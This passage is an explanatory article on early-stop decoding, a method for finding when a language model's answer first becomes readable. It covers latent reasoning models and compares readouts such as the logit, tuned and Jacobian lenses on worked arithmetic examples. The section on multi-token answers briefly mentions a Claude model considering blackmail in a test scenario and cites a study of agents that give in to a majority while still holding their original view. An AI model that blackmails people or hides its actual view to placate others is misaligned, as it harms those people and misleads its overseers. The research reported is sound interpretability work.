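# Early-stop decoding: finding when a language model's correct answer first becomes readable

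## Where in a model's working an answer can be read

Early-stop decoding is a technique for studying how language models arrive at their answers. A researcher interrupts a model partway through its work, makes it answer from what it has produced so far, and checks whether the answer is right. Repeating this at every possible stopping point, over many problems, shows how early the correct answer can be recovered. The technique belongs mainly to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models. It also has practical value because a model that could reliably stop early would cost less to run.

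*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) uses a school arithmetic problem as an illustration. Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 minutes for a sudoku, and over a weekend she finishes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The task is to find how long she spent on puzzles. The crosswords took 10 × 3 = 30 minutes and the sudokus 5 × 8 = 40, which makes 70. A language model that solves the problem ends by printing "70". When it first had the answer depends on where in its working one looks and on what "have" means.

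### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 Small, an old, small model still used in many of these experiments, has 12. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so in the question about Carmen, the "3" beside the crosswords can affect the vector at the end of the question. A small feed-forward network (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately.

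Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was already there, and Elhage and colleagues use the name residual stream for this running sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. The value of the stream at one position after one layer is a hidden state. At the top of the stack a final matrix, the unembedding *W*, turns the last hidden state *h* into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

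$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

If "70" comes out on top, the model prints "70", adds it to the input and starts again for the next token.

In this design, the first place to stop is after a layer. A hidden state has the same length after layer 6 as after layer 12, so a researcher can take the state at the last position after layer 6, skip the remaining layers and apply the unembedding directly. This method is called the logit lens. On Carmen's problem, it tests whether "70" already has the highest score at layer 6. The result may not make sense, because training an ordinary transformer fits the unembedding only to the output of the last layer.

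### Written reasoning

A model can do only a limited number of sequential calculations in one pass through its layers. Chain of thought gets around this limit by having the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, because each token it writes becomes input for later passes. The "30" in "10 × 3 = 30" may take all 12 layers to produce, but at the next position it is available from the first layer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 on arithmetic word problems. It got 42.9% of the test problems right when trained to write out its steps, and 16.5% when trained to answer immediately.

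Stopping here means cutting the text after a completed step and prompting for an immediate answer, which is called forced answering. If a researcher cuts Carmen's solution after "10 × 3 = 30" and appends "The answer is:", the model has to produce a number without having written down the sudoku time. Unlike the logit lens, which applies only the unembedding to a layer's hidden state, forced answering runs every layer on the added prompt, and those layers could multiply 5 by 8 and add the 30. A correct "70" therefore shows that the question, the first written step and one further run through the network were together enough to produce the answer.

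### Latent steps: Coconut and CODI

Written reasoning is slow, and Hao and colleagues argue that most of its tokens are there for fluency and contribute little to the reasoning. Latent reasoning keeps the extra steps but passes hidden vectors from one step to the next instead of writing text. Two latent reasoning designs, Coconut and CODI, appear throughout the work on early stopping.

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought") is Hao and colleagues' own design. In ordinary generation, the last hidden state at a position determines a token, and that token's embedding becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the last hidden state itself as the next input embedding. A special marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and a second marker switches it back to text. On Carmen's problem, the model would process the question and the first marker, run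 six latent steps by feeding each resulting vector back in, then process the second marker and print "70".

A model does not learn this easily, so Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and replaced the steps in stages. At stage *k*, they replaced the first *k* written steps with *k* × *c* latent steps. For arithmetic, they set *c* to 2 and ran three stages, giving six latent steps, then added a final stage that removed any remaining written reasoning. For logic puzzles, they set *c* to 1 and ran six stages, also giving six latent steps. A model trained directly on the final format scored 14.4% on the arithmetic test, compared with 34.1% for one trained in stages.

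The training penalises errors only in the text that comes after the latent steps, so latent vectors need only help to predict that text and need not spell out the written steps they replaced. One can still apply the unembedding to a latent vector and look at the top-scoring tokens, as Hao and colleagues do, but they did not design latent vectors to map back to words.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, arrive at a similar kind of model by a different route, self-distillation. A single model learns two tasks side by side. In the teacher task it sees a written solution and learns to generate it. In the student task it gets only the question, runs six latent steps and answers. A third term in the training objective ties the two together. At one token, the colon in "The answer is:", it penalises the distance between the hidden states of the two tasks at every layer:

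$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\left|a_l - b_l\right|$$

Here *M* is the number of layers, and *a*ₗ and *b*ₗ are the hidden states at layer *l* in the teacher task and the student task. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two tasks' prediction errors and *D*. *D* treats the teacher's states as fixed, so it only pulls the student's states towards the teacher's. Matching the states at the colon makes sense because attention can by then have gathered the results of all the written steps. With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% on the arithmetic test, compared with 44.1% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 24.5% for CODI without the matching term. Unlike Coconut, CODI passes each latent vector through a two-layer network before using it as the next input.

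When training CODI, Shen and colleagues delete the last step from the teacher's written solutions, because the model could otherwise copy the final number from it. This affects what we should expect to find in CODI's latent steps. Carmen's solution, for example, would end at 5 × 8 = 40, so the teacher's reasoning contains 30 and 40 but not the last addition, 30 + 40 = 70.

In their standard form, both designs run a fixed number of latent steps, usually six, however easy the problem is. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that chose when to stop, but it worked about as well, so they kept the fixed number for simplicity. An answer might therefore be ready well before the last step. To test this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe insert the end marker early. If they insert it after two latent steps, for example, the model switches to text and answers from the question and two vectors. Li, Bai and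 colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, likewise truncate the latent reasoning after step *k* and decode an answer from there. As when written reasoning is cut short, every layer still runs on the end marker and on the tokens of the answer after the latent reasoning stops.

### Looped models

Dilgren and Wiegreffe call Coconut and CODI "width-based" because each latent step adds a position to the sequence, and later positions can attend to it. The alternative is to add depth by running the same layers several times at the same positions.

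Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a depth-recurrent model of this kind, Huginn. It has two opening layers, a core of four layers and two closing layers. Only the core repeats. If *e* stands for the question as the opening layers encode it and *R* for the core, then pass *i* computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

starting from a random state *s*₀. The encoded question goes in afresh on every pass, so the state never has to carry the whole problem by itself. With 32 passes, the eight physical layers unroll to an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

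Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), repeats its entire stack of layers instead. The smaller version has 24 layers and the larger one 48. Both run the stack four times, so the larger model performs 192 layer applications per token.

The natural stopping point in these models is the end of a pass. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) note that the output head can produce next-token probabilities from the hidden state after any pass. On Carmen's problem, one could run two of Ouro's four passes, apply the head at the last position and check whether "70" has the highest probability.

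How well an answer can be read after an early pass depends on how the model was trained. Wang and Reid (2026) explain in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* that Ouro's training attaches the output head to the end of every pass and optimises all four predictions, so the model has been trained to make a prediction after pass two. Huginn's training optimises only the output of the closing layers, but it varies the number of passes at random, so those layers have had to work with short runs as well as long ones. A third looped model, Nanbeige, runs its stack twice and has no provision for stopping early. When Mishra and colleagues stopped it after one pass, its text degenerated and its scores fell to zero. The first pass may still have produced something useful that the output head could not use.

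### Probes, ablation and patching

Stopping a run is one way to examine a hidden state, and the studies of early stopping often combine it with three others.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen label from a model's hidden states while the model stays frozen. For example, one could train a probe to recover the crossword time, 30, from Carmen's second latent vector. Li and colleagues mostly use linear probes, which can do little computation of their own. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

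Ablation means removing part of a model's computation and checking for damage. Li and colleagues do this by overwriting a single latent vector with zeros, letting the rest of the run proceed as usual, and checking whether the final answer changes.

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from a different run. Suppose that in a second run, the problem says Carmen finished 2 crosswords instead of 3, making the right answer 60. If copying one latent vector from that run into the original changes the model's answer from "70" to "60", the vector carried information about the crosswords that the later computation used.

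### The test problems

Most of the problems come from four datasets. The sizes below are for the full test sets and come from Li and colleagues and from Dilgren and Wiegreffe.

| Dataset | What a problem asks | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | A grade-school arithmetic word problem, like Carmen's, with a number as the answer | 1,319 |
| CommonsenseQA | An everyday-knowledge question with five options, such as what satellite navigation has replaced (the atlas) | 1,221 |
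| PrOntoQA | Whether a statement about invented categories ("lorpuses", "yumpuses") is true or false, given a list of rules | 800 |
| ProsQA | Which of two invented categories a named individual belongs to, given a denser web of rules with more false trails | 500 |

For GSM8K, latent reasoning models usually train on GSM8K-Aug, an expanded set of about 385,000 problems that other researchers produced with GPT-4. Its solutions contain only equations, so it is easy to tell what each intermediate result should be. Hao and colleagues created ProsQA to have a task that required search. In each problem, a chain of rules leads from the individual to only one of the two categories. An average problem has 23 entities and categories, with 36 links among them.

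### Reading an answer and computing it

Suppose that a latent reasoning model's first correct step on Carmen's problem, the earliest stop at which it gives "70", comes after latent step two. The second step may have finished the sum. But the model may also have worked out the total while processing the question, in which case the latent steps only carried the number forward. Or the addition may have happened after the cut, in the layers that ran on the end marker. If a stop doesn't give "70", the model may not have computed the total yet, or it may hold the total in a form that this readout cannot pick up.

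Li and colleagues draw a related distinction in their experiments between the step at which a correct answer first becomes decodable and the steps on which the final answer depends. Anyone interpreting evidence from early stopping has to distinguish when a given readout can recover the answer from when, and in which part of the network, the model computed it.

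## Methods for turning a hidden state into an answer

In the largest version of GPT-2, a hidden state is a list of 1,600 numbers. To find an answer in it, a researcher needs a readout, a procedure that turns the numbers into a token. The simplest readouts multiply the state by one or two matrices, and the most elaborate run the whole model again. The same answer can become readable several layers earlier or later, depending on the readout.

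### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a blog post, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020). Its name refers to the scores that the unembedding gives to tokens, which researchers call logits. For the hidden state *h*ₗ after layer *l*, the formula is

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l))$$

Here "norm" is the model's final normalization, which rescales the state before the unembedding. A researcher applies the formula to the state at the last position of the prompt and checks whether the top token is the right answer. Repeating this for every layer shows the first layer where the right answer is the top token.

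The post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The first layers often gave nonsense, and later ones gave words of the right general type. The middle layers usually had a good guess, which the remaining layers refined. For text beginning "We train GPT-3, an aut", some layers gave "oreceptor" (as in "autoreceptor") before later ones gave "oregressive". Other answers appeared late. When a prompt repeated the words "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

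Suppose a toy model has three tokens, "30", "40" and "70", and each hidden state has three numbers. The unembedding uses these numbers, in order, as the tokens' scores, and we leave out the normalization. If the state after layer 6 is (0, 1, 3), softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, which gives 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and divides each result by their sum, 23.8. The probabilities are 4% for "30", 11% for "40" and 84% for "70", so the logit lens gives "70" at layer 6.

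### Why the middle layers are hard to read

The logit lens only works here if the third number already stands for "70" at layer 6. Suppose instead that layer 6 holds the same three numbers in a different order, (3, 0, 1), and that later layers only rearrange them into (0, 1, 3). The state at layer 6 already determines that the model will print "70", but the logit lens gives "30" with a probability of 84%.

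*interpreting GPT* raised the possibility that a network could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information, and the unembedding would then produce nonsense from them. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 mostly keeps to one set of coordinates. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a layer can easily leave the vector unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

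*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared how hidden states vary at different layers of Pythia 12B. The patterns of variation tended to be less alike the further apart the layers were. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers.

Even a lens that gives sensible words can be biased towards some of them. Belrose and colleagues averaged the probabilities from each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the averages from the final layer. In most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. In an early-stopping experiment, such a bias can produce false hits when the right answer is a token the lens favours, and can hide answers it disfavours.

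### The tuned lens

The tuned lens is Belrose and colleagues' correction. It starts from the fact that each layer adds its output to the stream. If *F*ₖ is what layer *k* adds, the final state is

$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} F_k(h_k)$$

The logit lens drops the whole sum, as if the remaining layers would add nothing. But their outputs need not average out to zero, and the unembedding may depend on that average being there. So the first correction is to put a constant vector *b*ₗ in place of the missing sum. The second is a matrix *A*ₗ that converts layer *l*'s coordinates into those of the final layer. Together they make an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant):

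$$\mathrm{tuned}(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l))$$

Training starts with *A*ₗ as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and then adjusts *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ on ordinary text while the model stays frozen. If *p* is the model's final probability for each token *v* and *q*ₗ is the lens's, training minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

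The divergence is zero when the lens's output distribution is identical to the model's. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target is always the model's own output, right or wrong, so training does not push the lens toward correct answers that the model itself does not give.

The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens depended on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, then removed them from the model's hidden states. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

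A tuned lens's accuracy in the earliest layers may come from its constant *b*ₗ, which is the same for every prompt, rather than from information in the hidden state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) analyzed a tuned lens for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the trained matrix was effectively the identity, and the whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant. In the toy model, adding (0, 0, 5) to every state would give "70" for nearly any problem, so the lens would look accurate from the first layer on a test where most answers were 70.

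### The Jacobian lens

A tuned lens can learn any relation between a state and the final output that holds in its training text, including relations that depend on computation the model has not yet done. Gurnee and colleagues' alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures how changing the state affects later states.

If one number in the hidden state at layer *l* and position *t* changes by a tiny amount, the final-layer state at that position shifts slightly when the rest of the model runs. Through attention, the final-layer states at later positions *t*′ shift too. For tiny changes, the shift is proportional to the change. The Jacobian is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the shift in the *i*-th number of the final-layer state per unit of change in the *j*-th number of the earlier state.

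On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes what a direction generally makes the model say with how that particular prompt uses it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, over all positions and over all later positions that each one can affect:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The lens then applies this average in place of the remaining layers:

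$$\mathrm{lens}_J(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l))$$

If *J*ₗ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the two are the same at the last layer.

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens agree when later layers only rearrange the numbers, as in the toy example. The derivative of a rearrangement is the same rearrangement, so both lenses turn (3, 0, 1) into (0, 1, 3) and give "70". They can differ when later layers do further computation.

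Suppose that at layer 6 the toy model has worked out the two parts of Carmen's total but has not added them, so that its state is (1, 1, 0). Later layers add 8 × max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 1.5) to the third number. This comes to 0 if only one part is present and 4 if both are. The final state is (1, 1, 4), and the model prints "70" with a probability of 91%. Three readouts of the state at layer 6 then give different results:

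- The logit lens gives "30" and "40" a probability of 42% each and "70" a probability of 16%.
- A tuned lens can learn to compute the third score as 4*h*₁ + 4*h*₂ + *h*₃ − 4. This matches what the later layers do whenever at least one part is present, so it gives "70" with a probability of 91%, before the model has added anything.
- For the Jacobian lens, the derivative of the third number with respect to either part is 8 on prompts where both are present and 0 elsewhere. If both are present in one prompt out of a hundred, the average is 0.08. The lens gives "30" and "40" a probability of 41% each and "70" a probability of 18%.

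The difference depends on the threshold in the later layers and on how the states are distributed. If hidden states were normally distributed, Stein's lemma would make the average derivative equal to the slope of the best least-squares linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a result of this type to connect the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout, and works out how much nonlinear layers and non-normal states make the two differ.

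Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference between lenses in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt was "red", which the model had to reach by first identifying the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. With network depth scaled from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at about the same depths as the Jacobian lens, but before layer 58 it gave only meaningless fragments.

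They then tested all three lenses on six sets of prompts, each of which required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably on every set, even when they built it by averaging over only 10 prompts. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, while the tuned lens was the best. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage of the Jacobian lens because they want to see intermediate work. A researcher who wants to know how soon the final output becomes predictable would prefer the tuned lens, though a predictable output is not necessarily one the model has already computed.

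Under the Jacobian lens, a final answer can appear late in the network, as it did for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. None of these numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the network. The lens ranked 21 first at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

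### Where the Jacobian lens stops working

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives mostly noise before about 38% of the network's depth. After about 92%, its top tokens switch from concepts the model is working with to the next token it is about to output. Gurnee and colleagues cannot say why the early layers give noise. These layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form that an average derivative, taken across so many later layers, fails to capture.

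Work on variants of the lens suggests that the lens itself causes at least part of the problem. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-Lens, which changes how derivatives pass back through the network so that errors accumulate less. It reads earlier layers more cleanly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* sorts hidden states into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each, and combines them using a weight for each cluster. In the toy model, clustering could put the prompts that contain both parts of the sum in their own group, where the average derivative would be 8 instead of 0.08. The lens would then give "70" from the unfinished state, much as the tuned lens does.

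The lens's advantage over the logit lens may also depend on the model. An independent attempt to reproduce it in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium failed. The main test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Building the other lens from 150 text sequences instead of 30 changed little.

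This test is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' main result, since they also found the Jacobian lens worst at predicting the next token. It did not include problems with known intermediate steps, where they found the Jacobian lens strongest. A second test, closer to that lens's purpose, looked for the tokens one to five positions further on, and the logit lens again did better. Both models are also far smaller than the ones Gurnee and colleagues studied, and the logit lens was first found to work in the GPT-2 family. The result still matters for early stopping because many Coconut and CODI experiments use GPT-2. A researcher who switched to the Jacobian lens in those experiments might find answers later, or not at all.

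### How far the apparent onset can move

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives an example of how much the lens matters. A 125-million-parameter model with 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, completes the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". Oskin decoded what each layer added to the residual stream. Signs of the completion appeared only in layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with a tuned lens. At layer 5, the top token from the feed-forward part was "opposite", which fits a model working out an antonym. Across the middle layers more generally, decoding accuracy was about 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens and 0.30–0.36 with a learned linear lens.

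The six-layer shift comes from one prompt and one training run, and it depends on what counts as an appearance. At layer 3, "worst" was the last of the five tokens that Oskin lists for the feed-forward part, and it was missing from the lists for the next few layers. It ranked first only in layers 9 to 11. Counting an answer only when it has the highest score could therefore give a much smaller shift for the same model.

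The layer at which an answer first becomes readable depends on the readout method, so a statement like "the answer becomes readable at layer 20" is incomplete without the name of the method. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) fed images into language models and measured how often "dog" outscored "cat" on the parts of an image that showed a dog, minus how often it did so on pictures of cats. In the main test, the newer Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer, while the logit lens was weak and unstable until about layer 50. In three Qwen models, however, the Jacobian lens showed no comparable early signal, and the logit lens was the better of the two in the late layers.

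### Trained probes

A lens keeps the model's own unembedding, while a probe puts a trained classifier in its place. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ph_l + c)$$

where training sets the matrix *P* and the constant *c*. The labels can be anything the researcher chooses, such as the right answer to each problem.

This flexibility makes a probe's success harder to interpret. If the labels are right answers, the probe may learn to solve problems that the model gets wrong. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish information "encoded in" a state from information merely "computable from" it. For example, a probe with several layers of its own could take 30 and 40 from Carmen's hidden state and learn to add them.

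One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. Nothing in the hidden states corresponds to these labels, so any accuracy on them comes from the probe's own capacity to fit patterns. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. Barez and colleagues also recommend using the simplest probe that works.

Probes are also limited to the labels in their training data, so they suit questions with two or five options better than arithmetic, where the answer could be any number.

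### Running the remaining layers

*SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own upper layers to decode the answer. After layer *l*, it keeps only the hidden states of the start token, a marker that comes before all the text, and the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the answer. These two states pass through the remaining layers, and the unembedding then produces a prediction as usual. The method itself needs no training, although Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on the test tasks.

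On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SimLens did better than chance from layer 14 and matched the full model by layer 18. The logit lens only began to improve at layer 21 and stayed behind until layer 28. The gap was larger on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions. At layer 16 of LLaMA-7B, SimLens was right 84.9% of the time, and direct decoding from the same layer was right 0.0% of the time. Guessing between yes and no would be right about half the time, so the top token from direct decoding was presumably neither of them, and part of the gap comes from letting the readout choose among all the tokens in the vocabulary.

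On three newer models, Ma and colleagues scored the candidate answers instead. SimLens and the logit lens then had accuracies within about one percentage point of each other at their best layers, but SimLens's best layer was usually several layers earlier.

The answer SimLens produces may already be present in the hidden state, or the upper layers may compute it. Attention only carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the start token's state is the same for every question, and all the information about a particular question must come from the state at the last position. The upper layers therefore can't retrieve a missing number from the question. But if the last position's state held both 30 and 40, they could still add them.

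Ma and colleagues also trained a linear map to imitate SimLens's predictions at each layer. The map doesn't use the model's upper layers, but it also gave useful answers earlier than the logit lens and the tuned lens. This suggests that SimLens's early answers don't depend entirely on computation in the upper layers, though even a linear map can learn to complete a simple sum, as in the toy model.

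Some readouts run more of the model than others. One of these is Patchscopes, which Barez and colleagues describe. It copies a hidden state into a second prompt and runs the model from there. The second prompt might be "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", with the copied state in place of the question mark, so that the model outputs whatever the state represents. The model wasn't trained on transplanted states, which can distort the result.

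Full early-stop decoding, which includes forced answering, adds the most computation because every layer runs on the new tokens. Unlike in SimLens, the model can also attend to the question and to every step before the cut.

### Readouts in order of added computation

The table runs from the readout that adds the least computation after the stop to the one that adds the most.

| Readout | What runs after the stop | What it learns beforehand |
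|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Final normalization and unembedding of one state | Nothing |
| Jacobian lens | The same, after multiplying by one matrix | The average effect of a state on later final-layer states |
| Tuned lens | The same, after multiplying by one matrix and adding a constant | How to match the model's final output |
| Linear probe | A classifier with one matrix and a constant | How to match the researcher's labels |
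| Nonlinear probe | A small network | How to match the researcher's labels |
| SimLens | All remaining layers, at two positions | Nothing |
| Patchscopes | The layers above the insertion point, on a second prompt | Nothing |
| Full early-stop decoding | Every layer for each new token, with access to all earlier positions | Nothing |

The order is only approximate for the first few rows, which all need very little compute. These methods differ mainly in their training. A linear probe does no more arithmetic than a tuned lens, but it can learn information from its labels that the model never computed. For looped models, the coda lens runs the closing layers on an intermediate state, so its compute falls between that of the single-matrix readouts and full decoding.

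The more powerful readouts, near the bottom, are more likely to solve a problem themselves. The weaker ones, near the top, are more likely to miss an answer that is present, as the logit lens does when layer 6 stores its numbers in a different order from the final layer. The apparent onset is therefore likely to be earlier with a more powerful readout, even though the model's computation is the same.

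However, more computation does not guarantee an earlier answer. A latent reasoning model that always ran six steps in training was not trained to answer after two. If it fails when a researcher stops it there, the cause may be the unfamiliar situation rather than missing information.

Comparing several readouts on the same states helps determine whether a state already contains the answer. If the logit lens gives the right answer at some layer across many problems with different answers, a bias towards certain tokens cannot explain the result. The answer must be nearly explicit in the state, because the lens has almost no capacity to compute it. If only full early-stop decoding succeeds, the state may hold the answer in different coordinates, or it may hold only the information needed to compute it. Distinguishing between these two cases requires a different kind of experiment, such as activation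 patching.

### Answers longer than one token

All the lenses described so far score single tokens, but many answers are longer. Some models split numbers into digits, so that "70" becomes "7" followed by "0". The model predicts the "7" from the state at the last position of the prompt. It normally predicts the "0" one position later, after it has output the "7" and run through its layers again. A lens applied at that last prompt position can therefore find a "7" without showing whether the model has computed 70, 72 or 7. If a researcher counts a matching first token as a correct answer, some of the early successes will be accidental.

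The Jacobian lens also has trouble with words that span several tokens. When a Claude model was considering blackmail in a test scenario, Gurnee and colleagues found only the fragment "black" near the top of the lens's list. The lens became much worse at finding intermediate concepts as their names grew from one token to four, and averaging the scores of a name's tokens did not help.

*Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original view, reduces confusion between names that share tokens. It represents each name by the first token of each main word, leaving out generic words such as "University". If two competing names in the same problem share a token, the study removes it from both, and it excludes from the count any name with no tokens left. It also subtracts how often an unrelated control name appears in the lens's top 100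 tokens. An early-stopping experiment could use the same rules for answers that begin with the same token.

Other methods look for whole words or phrases. Gurnee and colleagues built their template lens by having a Claude model write short passages that a given word would naturally continue. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages and compared the averages across about 12,700 words. This gives each word its own direction, however many tokens it has, and the lens found long names about as often as short ones. But the researcher has to choose the words in advance, and the method sometimes jumps ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does.

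*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes the Concept Lens, which generates possible concepts instead of using a fixed list. It generates them from the original prompt and first-token clues, such as "black", taken from another lens. It then scores each concept by comparing a representation of it with the original hidden state. In 2,400 tests on five models, the right concept was among the top ten 36.6% of the time with clues from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% with clues from the R-Lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The method needs more computation after the stop. It could also work out a likely answer from the prompt while generating candidates, instead of reading it from the hidden state, although the comparison should remove some candidates that the state does not support.

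Full early-stop decoding handles long answers without trouble because the model generates them token by token. But each new token takes another pass through all the layers, with the earlier tokens of the answer as extra input. The model therefore has several more passes in which to calculate before it produces the last digit of a long number.

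## Defining the first correct step and the cumulative solved fraction

Stopping a model after each step of its reasoning gives a series of answers to each problem. For each problem, Li and colleagues record the earliest step at which the answer is correct, called the first correct step. They then plot the cumulative solved fraction, which is the share of problems answered correctly at or before each step.

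Let $\hat{y}_i^{(k)}$ be the decoded answer to problem *i* when the reasoning stops after step *k*, and let $y_i^*$ be the gold answer, meaning the correct answer in the dataset's key. A full run has *T* steps (six in Li and colleagues' models). The first correct step is

$$k_i = \min\left(\{k \in \{1,\dots,T\} : \hat{y}_i^{(k)} = y_i^*\} \cup \{\infty\}\right)$$

If the six stops on Carmen's problem give 30, 40, 70, 70, 70 and 70, its first correct step is 3. If no stop gives 70, infinity is the only member of the set, so *k*ᵢ is infinite.

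The cumulative solved fraction is the share of the *N* problems whose first correct step is *k* or earlier:

$$S(k) = \frac{\left|\{i : k_i \le k\}\right|}{N}$$

The vertical bars stand for the number of problems in the set.

S(*k*) can never fall. A problem with a first correct step of 2 counts as solved at step 2 and at every later step, whatever the model answers there. We can also write this as a running maximum. If $c_{i,j}$ is 1 when the answer at step *j* is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

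$$S(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j\le k} c_{i,j}$$

In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) use the same measure, which they call the ever-pass rate, for diffusion language models. These models draft a whole text at once and revise it over many steps.

### A worked example

Suppose a model runs four steps on each of five arithmetic problems, and a researcher decodes an answer after every step.

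| Gold answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | First correct step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 30 | 18 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 45 | 15 | 45 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | ∞ |

These rows give three different curves:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(*k*): right at this step or an earlier one | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
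| Accuracy: right at this step | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Right from this step to the end | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

S(*k*) exceeds accuracy when the model has given a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one. At step 2, the gap is 0.2 because the model has changed its answer from 7 to 9 on the problem with gold answer 7. At step 3, the gap grows to 0.4 because the model has also changed a correct 45 to 60. At step 4, the gap returns to 0.2 because the model has gone back to 7 but not to 45.

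Accuracy exceeds the bottom row when a correct answer is later lost. The difference at step 1 is again the 7, and at step 2 it is the 45. The two rows agree at the last step because no answer can change after it. S(*k*) and accuracy agree at the first step because the model has not yet had a chance to drop a correct answer.

Accuracy can therefore fall while S(*k*) stays flat or rises. Between steps 2 and 3, accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while S(*k*) stays at 0.8. Wang and colleagues found a large loss on GSM8K, where one diffusion model gave the right answer at some point on 80.5% of the problems but ended with it on only 68.5%.

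A researcher who wants to count only answers that stay correct can plot the bottom row instead. This curve can't fall either, because fewer answers have to be correct when counting from a later step.

### How much of the curve guessing can produce

One right answer is enough for a problem to count towards S(*k*) for good, so lucky guesses accumulate. Suppose a model picks at random among *m* options at every stop, and that each pick is independent of the others. It misses at one stop with probability 1 − 1/*m* and at all of the first *k* stops with probability (1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ. The expected curve is

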